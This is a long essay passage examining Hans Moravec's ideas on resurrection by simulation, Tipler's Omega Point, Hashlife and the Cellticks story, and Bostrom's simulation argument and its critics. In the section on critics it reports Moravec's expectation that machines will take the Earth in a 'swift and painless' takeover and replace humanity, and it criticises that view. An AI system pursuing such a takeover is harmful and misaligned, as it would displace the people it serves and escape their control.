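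This would bring back Isaac Newton only if enough traces of him survive to single him out and the simulator can find the history that left them. Pattern identity must also be true; otherwise, the result would only be someone very like Newton.

The surviving traces are the weakest part of the reconstruction proposal. Moravec puts a brain at 10¹⁵ bits. If Newton's genome and everything he wrote survived, they would come to about 10¹⁰ bits, or roughly a gigabyte. Even if each of those bits ruled out half of the remaining possible brains, 999,990,000,000,000 bits would still be undecided, leaving 2 to that power candidates.

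This overstates the difficulty, since most of those patterns would not be working brains and many of the others would differ only in ways that nobody would notice. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *resurrecting all humans ever lived as a technical problem* tried to allow for this, and guessed that about 10¹¹ bits would specify a mind to within its normal day-to-day variation. That is ten thousand times fewer bits, but a gigabyte of evidence would still leave nine-tenths of them undetermined. The same contributor thought that DNA and a social media history might come pretty close to specifying people alive today, but that anyone cremated before the computer age "is gone for good".

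The New Atlantis makes a similar point without the arithmetic. Biographers keep writing new lives of Abraham Lincoln because the known facts support many interpretations, and a simulator would have even less to go on for Newton's mother. The magazine adds that records are external, so an email shows what its writer wanted someone to read, which may not be what the writer felt. This is a good reason to doubt the reconstruction. The magazine also argues that feeling and creativity cannot be reduced to data at all, but that objection rejects pattern identity itself and would apply equally to someone with a perfect brain scan.

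Moravec told Platt in 1995 that future machines could reconstruct human society by tracing atomic events backward in time. The known laws of atomic physics work in reverse as well as forwards, so a complete description of the present would in principle determine the past. But that description would have to include the light and heat that have escaped from the Earth, which no instrument can catch up with. Light that left Newton's window in 1687, for example, is now more than three hundred light years away.

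*Resurrection through simulation*, another essay from the same online community, accepts that reversing history atom by atom would be extremely impractical. It instead proposes simulating history forwards from rough knowledge of the past, using surviving evidence to keep the simulation on course.

In a message to the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement of technological optimists, Sandberg (2000) estimated how long it would take to simulate a billion years of life on Earth, with brains in detail and the planet's core only roughly. One run would take 10,000 to a million years with molecular electronics, and weeks or months with a computer that used nuclear interactions, which might be made from a neutron star. He offered the estimate as Saturday morning entertainment, and concluded that the machine could sample only a few of the possible timelines.

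Even if each run took a week, ten billion years would allow only about 500 billion runs. Trying that many histories at random is enough to settle 39 yes-or-no questions about the past, but specifying a mind takes at least 10¹¹ answers. A clever program would do far better than random trials, because it could abandon a history as soon as it conflicted with the evidence. This would make it easier to find a history that fits, but many others, each with a different Newton writing the *Principia*, would fit just as well.

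Moravec thought an out-of-date backup would save most of a person, but an approximate reconstruction of Newton might not. A backup starts as an exact copy and lacks only what happened afterwards, while the reconstructed Newton would have the right published opinions but invented private memories. By 1992 Moravec seems to have expected such inventions, since in *Pigs in Cyberspace* a future mind's recall of someone from the past may be historically accurate or "artistically enhanced", depending on what that mind wants.

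### Tipler's way around the missing evidence

The physicist Frank Tipler avoided relying on traces of the dead by proposing to emulate everyone who could have lived. The real Newton would be among them, and nobody would need to know which one he was. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), Tipler presents the resurrection of the dead as part of a larger claim that the central doctrines of Judeo-Christian theology follow from the laws of physics.

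The scheme requires enormous computing power because, by Tipler's estimate, a human being could be in about 10 to the power 10⁴⁵ different states, far too many for any machine in an ordinary universe to simulate. He therefore assumed a closed universe that stops expanding and collapses. Life spreads through all of it before the collapse, then steers the collapse to make it uneven, which creates temperature differences that power computers. As the universe shrinks, the available energy grows without limit and the computers run ever faster. They complete infinitely many steps before the final moment, which Tipler called the Omega Point, so they can simulate every possible person.

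The 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating undermined this. Such a universe does not collapse, and any civilization in it can reach only a limited amount of energy. Since 2024, a large survey of galaxies has produced hints that the acceleration may be weakening, but that would not by itself imply a collapse.

Tipler's scheme would also be a strange way to rescue people, because for every real person it brought back, it would create a vast number who never lived, including people with every possible false memory of misery. *You Only Live Twice*, a later paper on resurrection by simulation, proposes a more modest use of chance, in which random events fill the gaps in a simulated life. It also discusses what to do about suffering inside the simulation and about people who don't want to come back.

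### Admirers and critics

The Extropians took an early interest in Moravec. Moravec's list of *Publications* shows that *Pigs in Cyberspace*, which had first appeared in a volume for librarians, ran in the movement's magazine *Extropy* in January 1993. In 1994 Max More, a founder of the movement, invited Moravec to contribute to its first conference. By then Extropians were also reading Tipler, and the two men's ideas became mixed. A message of December 1999, *Re: Afterlife?*, credits Moravec with Tipler's plan for a machine that resurrects every *possible* person.

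Hanson also wrote for *Extropy*. His 1994 article on uploads and his book *The Age of Em* (2016) applied ordinary economics to Moravec's transferred minds. If anyone can copy a skilled worker cheaply, wages fall until they barely cover the cost of running the copy. Bostrom also has a documented link to Moravec, whose 1998 paper on brains and computer hardware he invited for the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

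In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of astronomy Steven Dick (2003) quotes *Mind Children* and applies its argument to the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, asking what follows if other civilizations have had time to make the same transition. He calculates that the first intelligent life could have appeared seven and a half billion years ago. If a technological civilization stays biological for about a thousand years and lasts a billion, only one in a million is biological now, and astronomers should not confine their search to planets around stars like the sun.

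The one-in-a-million estimate depends entirely on the assumed lifetime of a billion years. Dick acknowledges that our own civilization is the only data point, and that it shows only that a civilization can last at least a century. Tipler had earlier argued that self-reproducing machines could settle the galaxy within a few million years, so if anyone had built them, they should be here. Dick replies that machine minds may have a very different psychology and little interest in talking to us. That could explain why we hear nothing, but not why the stars are still there if such minds convert everything they reach into cyberspace.

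Moravec's phrase "mind children" is still in use. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, an article for *The Guardian*, begins at a Silicon Valley dinner party. By one guest's paraphrase, the host told guests who worked in AI that they were the last generation who would need to think about procreating biologically, because they could upload themselves instead. This differs from Moravec's idea, in which mind children were machines that would succeed us and uploading was a way for their human parents to keep up.

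Other readers were appalled. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose reviewed the book in *Matter Over Mind* (1990) and, by Platt's count, used the word "horrific" twice. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum was born to Jewish parents and fled Nazi Germany in 1936, according to Pörksen's *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*.

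Platt does not report Weizenbaum's reasons for the comparison. It is unfair as a comparison of intentions, since Moravec never called for anyone to be harmed. But Moravec did welcome a future in which superior beings replace the existing population, and this may be the similarity Weizenbaum saw.

When Platt put the general charge to him, Moravec replied that the robots would be a continuation of us, and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. He compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder, and said of those who disliked the boulder, "they'll get used to it!" He also said that nobody would be forced, because customers could choose whether to buy each new kind of robot.

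People can decline to buy a housecleaning robot, but the choice Moravec describes does not extend to what comes later. In the same interview, he expects machines from space to want the Earth for their own purposes, and he doubts that humanity would last long after that. He thinks the takeover would be "swift and painless". Moravec calls the robots our children, but children do not normally do this to their parents. His remaining consolation is that the robots are more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are. That could work for people whose minds the machines had already recorded, but resurrecting anyone who died earlier depends on traces that have mostly gone.

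## Simulated worlds and the simulation argument

Moravec imagined bringing back the dead with a simulator that would run our own history. The last chapter of *Mind Children* discusses a far simpler artificial world, the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented around 1970. Moravec kept returning to simulated worlds over the decade after the book, and by 1992 he had concluded that ours is almost certainly one of them. Bostrom made the idea famous in 2003 with a more careful argument in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*

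Life is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all change at each step under the same local rule. Each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, and a dead cell with exactly three comes to life. Every other cell is dead at the next step. Some patterns in Life work as general-purpose computers, so if a computer can run a mind, a pattern in Life can too.

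### Leaping ahead with Hashlife

In *Exploiting Regularities in Large Cellular Spaces* (1984), the programmer Bill Gosper described a method, now called Hashlife, that runs Life much faster than checking every cell at every step. It works because nothing in Life can spread faster than one cell per step. A block of 4 × 4 cells therefore determines by itself what its four middle cells will be one step later. There are only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible blocks of this size. The program works out this result for each block the first time it appears, stores it, and looks it up whenever the same block appears again, anywhere on the grid and at any time.

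The program builds results for larger blocks from those for smaller ones. An 8 × 8 block contains nine overlapping 4 × 4 blocks, and looking up all nine gives the middle 6 × 6 cells one step later. Those cells contain four overlapping 4 × 4 blocks, and looking these up gives the middle 4 × 4 cells two steps later. The program stores that result too. Doubling a block's width doubles the number of steps the program can jump ahead, so a block 1,024 cells wide gives its middle 256 steps later. In a 2006 article for *Dr. Dobb's*, Tomas Rokicki reported running some Life patterns for trillions of generations this way. The method relies on repetition, though, so it would speed up a world full of new events much less.

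In the review *MindChildren* (2023), ^z, who exchanged emails with Moravec in the 1970s, says the book explains Gosper's Hashlife algorithm in four pages and then applies it just as briefly to our universe. Hashlife relies on a limit to how fast effects can spread, and our universe has such a limit, the speed of light. But Hashlife also requires identical blocks to have identical futures, and quantum mechanics, as most physicists interpret it, allows their futures to differ.

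A mind in Life would not notice the leaps, because its memories at step 256 would be the same whether or not the program had displayed the steps in between. If someone could prove how a Life universe ends, a program could jump straight from the first state to the last. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, a blog post that takes the example from *Mind Children*, treats this as differing from Hashlife only in degree. But unlike Hashlife, which skips only what it has already worked out, this program would skip lives that nobody had worked out. If a mind and its surroundings returned exactly to an earlier state, Hashlife would look up the day that followed, and it is hard to say whether the mind would live that day twice. The question might not have mattered to Moravec, since he counted two identical copies as one person.

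### The Cellticks

Brian Hayes's *Computational Creationism* (1999), an essay for *American Scientist*, quotes from Moravec's story about such minds. In the story, intelligent beings called the Cellticks evolve in a large game of Life and work out its rule. They realise that their universe is running down. Different patterns can lead to the same next pattern, so every step destroys some of the original variety.

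They also notice that, very rarely, a cell breaks the rule. After recording many violations, they find that those in distant regions are correlated, and guess that these regions lie close together in some larger universe. From this they infer the layout of the computer that runs them and learn its machine language. They spell out a message on the programmer's screen. The programmer gives their computer cameras and microphones and later makes it mobile. They all then set off to look for a further level of reality before this one runs down too.

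Hayes pointed out that the Cellticks succeed only because the computer malfunctions. A program on a machine that works properly cannot discover what it is running on. It might find signs of an Apple II in memory, but another computer could be imitating an Apple II, including its bugs. Ten years after the book, Moravec assumed that the program ran correctly, and wrote that the inhabitants of a simulation might deduce its laws, but not the nature of the computer or even its existence.

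The story shows what it might be like to live in a simulated world. It gives no reason to think that we do.

### From a beholder's thoughts to a replay

In Moravec's 1986 essay, a superintelligent being can simulate a person without a computer, by reading a complete description of them and reasoning out what will happen to them. To that person, existence "in the thoughts of a beholder" feels as real as any other kind. The being can save effort by skipping the boring parts, lumping together alternatives it does not care to distinguish, or choosing an ending and reasoning backwards to what must have led to it, as novelists do. Moravec thought the person might notice these shortcuts. He pointed out that in quantum mechanics, too, unobserved events happen in all possible ways at once, with measurable effects.

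*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review of ways to detect other civilizations, still lists resource-saving shortcuts that show up as quantum phenomena among the possible signs of a simulation. However, an ordinary computer would need far more computation to simulate quantum behaviour than to simulate definite outcomes. To track 300 particles with two possible states each, it may need 2³⁰⁰ numbers, which is more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

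In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec discusses what is likely as well as what is possible. To the minds of a universe converted to computation, he suggests, we would be what bacteria are to us. People occasionally think about a particular bacterium, and one of these minds may occasionally think about a particular human. If it recalls the person in enough detail, the person is alive again inside the recollection. Such minds are so powerful that even if they spend only a tiny part of their effort on the human past, they will replay all of our history many times, in many variations. He concludes that the present moment "almost certainly is" one of these replays, and most likely a fabrication that never happened physically. Platt's profile of him repeats the conclusion in a passage that Elon University preserves in a collection of predictions, calling our world "just an advanced version of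 SimCity".

### Any process as any world

Moravec's *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998, first published online in 1996) makes the much stranger claim that, under the right interpretation, a ticking clock simulates the history of a world and the jostling of atoms in a rock is a conscious mind. A weather simulation is a series of numbers, and a second program turns the numbers into pictures of clouds. That second program is an interpretation, a rule that assigns a picture to each state of the machine. A huge table with one entry per state could do the same job. Such a table can pair any series of states, including those of a clock or a rock, with any series of pictures.

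Moravec accepted this, though most people would take it as proof that the argument had gone wrong, because he saw no obvious point where an interpretation becomes too far-fetched to count. He concluded that all possible worlds already exist, as numbers do for Plato, and that running a simulation only lets someone look at one rather than creating it.

But if everything simulates everything, calling a machine a simulation of ancient Rome is no more informative than calling a teacup one. A commenter on the blog post gives the example of someone who punches another person in the face and wants to know whether it hurt. The puncher learns nothing from hearing that the multiverse contains every possible painful punch.

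Moravec saw part of this when he compared the set of all interpretations to a library of every possible book. Finding a particular book there takes as much effort as writing it, and he granted that the whole library "contains no information". That comparison answers his argument about the rock. When someone reads a mind into a rock, the table used to interpret it must already contain the mind's whole history, so the rock contributes nothing. When a computer runs a weather program, a short viewing program is enough, because the computer has done the calculation. There may be no sharp line between the two cases, but they are very different.

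He also answered the objection that a fixed record, unlike a real simulation, cannot respond to anyone. He argued that a book can respond if it sends readers who choose answer A to one page and those who choose B to another. This is true, but after a hundred such choices the book needs about 10³⁰ endings, while a program that responds just as well can fit on a disk.

Moravec argued that if the suffering in a simulated world exists whether or not anyone runs the program, people who simulate individuals in agony are not necessarily more wicked than novelists who write unhappy characters. In his view, the harm lies in what watching does to viewers and in the chance that a tortured mind escapes into the network. Few people would accept this reasoning about real victims, and he drew no firm distinction that would protect them. He said that mistreating people matters more than mistreating fictional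 characters because it has worse consequences in our own future, and he denied that the people's suffering is more real.

The view also undermines the 1992 claim. If every clock and rock contains every possible history, there are infinitely many replays and infinitely many originals, and we can't say which are more common. In a mailing-list message, *Alternate deductive route to the existence of all universes* (1999), Moravec offered a way to compare the odds again, by proposing that we should expect to find ourselves in the universes that take the least information to specify. But by that standard he placed us in the ordinary physical universe for as long as we live. In the 1998 essay, being reconstituted in the minds of superintelligent successors is only one of the things that might happen to us after death.

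### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's argument begins with a count. Suppose that a fraction *f* of civilizations at our level of technology go on to run detailed simulations of their ancestors, and that those which do so run *N* of them on average. Each unsimulated history is then matched, on average, by *fN* simulated ones. If all histories contain about the same number of people,

fraction of people who are simulated = *fN* / (*fN* + 1).

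If *f* = 0.01 and *N* = 1,000, there are ten simulated histories for every unsimulated one, so the fraction is 10/11, or about 0.91. If *f* is one in a million and *N* is still 1,000, the fraction is about 0.001.

Bostrom treats *f* as the product of two fractions, the fraction of civilizations that reach a "posthuman" stage with enormous computing power and the fraction of those that are willing and able to run such simulations. Because he expects *N* to be extremely large, he concludes that either almost no civilizations reach that stage, or almost none of those that do run ancestor simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. He does not say which is true, and in 2003 he thought it sensible to divide one's belief roughly evenly among the three.

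The result depends heavily on the assumption of equal populations. If the 99 in every 100 civilizations that never run simulations each have a thousand times as many people as the one that does, the simulated fraction in the example above falls from 91% to about 1%. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a fix for this flaw in 2011.

Both men assume that a simulated person would be conscious. Moravec says the remembered person would be as alive in the recollection as anywhere, and Bostrom says the program must reproduce the brain's processes in fine detail, perhaps down to single synapses. Both also think that computing power will be plentiful. Bostrom estimates that simulating everyone who has ever lived would take 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations, although the factors he lists give about ten times that. The discrepancy hardly matters, because he estimates that a single planet-sized computer could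 perform 10⁴² operations per second.

Moravec and Bostrom differ on the next two premises. Moravec assumes that minds of this power will arise and that they will replay the human past, whereas Bostrom represents these premises as two fractions and leaves their values open. In the formula, Moravec's assumptions amount to setting *f* close to one and *N* very high, from which "almost certainly" follows.

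Moravec's own writings give reasons to doubt the second assumption. In the market he described in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, somebody would have to pay for the replays. Bostrom says the second possibility in his argument, that almost nobody runs ancestor simulations, would require advanced civilizations to develop in strikingly similar ways. Moravec had argued in 1986 that competition would make all surviving lineages end up alike. If those lineages have no interest in their ancestors, they will not run replays.

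Moravec also infers the odds that the present moment is a replay from the number of replays, without giving a reason for this step. Bostrom supplies one, a "bland indifference principle". Under this principle, if a fraction *x* of people with experiences like ours are simulated, and we have no evidence about which group we are in, we should believe to degree *x* that we are simulated.

### What Bostrom took from Moravec

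The idea that our world might be a model someone built is older than both *Mind Children* and the simulation argument. In Daniel Galouye's novel *Simulacron-3* (1964), researchers who have built a simulated city learn that they live in a simulation too. Stanisław Lem wrote about an inventor who builds a toy kingdom in a box for a deposed tyrant. When the inventor protests that it is only a model, his friend asks how he knows there are no civilizations a hundred million times larger than theirs.

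Hayes came closer to Bostrom's reasoning in 1999, in the essay that retells the story of the Cellticks. He imagined a tower of worlds, each simulating the one below, and thought we were unlikely to be at the top or the bottom. Since we have built no simulated civilizations, we would have to be at the bottom, so he thought it safe to assume that we are real. If we ever built one, he added, we might have to conclude that we are simulated ourselves. His argument that we are real fails if each world runs many simulations, because most worlds are then at the bottom. With a thousand simulations per world and two levels below the top, there are 1 + 1,000 + 1,000,000 worlds, and 99.9% of them are at the bottom. Bostrom likewise argued that creating our own ancestor simulations would be strong evidence that we live in one.

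Bostrom cites Moravec twice in the 2003 paper, but not for the replay. One note lists Moravec's book *Robot* among works arguing that computers will eventually be able to support conscious minds. Another cites *Mind Children* for Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, based on the retina. Bostrom gives the figure as 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is the higher estimate Moravec reached later.

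Bostrom certainly knew some of Moravec's work before then, because he had invited the 1998 paper on computer hardware that Moravec lists among his publications. In an exchange about that paper, Hanson and Moravec (1998), Moravec admitted to being "better at making up ideas than fighting for them". Some of the people Bostrom thanks in 2003 also knew Moravec's ideas. One of them, Hal Finney, discussed Moravec's thought experiment about intelligent life in Conway's game in *Re: TECH: Fractal Tardis Brains* (1999), two years before Bostrom's first draft.

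None of this shows that Bostrom had read *Pigs in Cyberspace*. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ* (2025), he traces the argument to his work on probability and on future technology, and does not mention Moravec. He had tried a rough version on colleagues at conferences for a couple of years, then saw how to make it rigorous while walking to the gym at Yale.

### Objections

Both arguments depend on the premise that minds can run on computers, which Penrose and the philosophers John Searle and Hubert Dreyfus have argued against in different ways. Bostrom assumes this premise without defending it.

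*Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* (2025) goes further and concludes that our universe is "definitely not a simulation". It argues that a complete theory of physics must include truths that no algorithm can establish, so no computer could reproduce everything there is. But a simulator only has to produce the next state, which it can do without being able to prove every truth about the world it is running. For example, no algorithm can decide, for every starting pattern in the Game of Life, whether it will eventually die out, yet any desktop computer can run the game.

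Other critics doubt that we may reason as if we were picked at random from everyone with experiences like ours. Bostrom defends this reasoning with an analogy to genetics. If 90% of people carry a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects, someone who has never been tested for it should be 90% confident of carrying it. He gives a similar answer to the suggestion that we may live before the first simulations. Provided that most people like us are simulated, nearly all of them would be wrong if everyone in our position guessed that. Neither answer helps Moravec much, because he still had to establish that most people like us are simulated.

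A subtler objection is that if we are simulated, our evidence about what computers can do comes from simulated physics and may be no guide to the world outside. Bostrom replies that in that case we are in a simulation, so his third possibility is true anyway. That doesn't quite follow, because we could be in a simulation without nearly everyone being simulated. But the reply preserves the conclusion most readers care about, that we are probably in a simulation unless one of the first two possibilities is true.

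In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza estimated the energy needed to simulate the visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at the coarsest resolution that would still fit observations of high-energy neutrinos. He found all three out of reach for anyone in a universe with physics like ours. Bostrom, however, argues that a simulator doesn't need to compute the neutrinos. It can leave out whatever no one is looking at, invent plausible readings when someone builds a detector, and edit the memory of anyone who notices a mistake. Bostrom's simulator resembles the lazy beholder Moravec described in 1986, but it can also hide its mistakes.

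This reply is probably enough to answer Vazza, but it requires the simulator to track what billions of people are about to check and keep all the invented answers consistent. Bostrom conceded in 2003 that computers might have to be simulated down to their individual logic elements, because people can verify what computers do, and that simulating our machines might one day take more computing power than simulating our brains. He thinks simulators could step in before the demand grew too large, for instance by ending a simulated civilization that was about to run simulations of its own.

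Some physicists have proposed looking for signs of an underlying grid, much as the Cellticks did. Such a grid might affect the directions from which the most energetic cosmic rays arrive. Bostrom thinks a superintelligent simulator would be unlikely to use so crude a method, and could fake the results if it did. He also agrees with the philosopher Preston Greene that it would be better not to run a test that worked. If a simulation is meant to show how unsimulated civilizations develop, it would lose its value once its inhabitants discovered they were simulated, and whoever runs it might switch it off.
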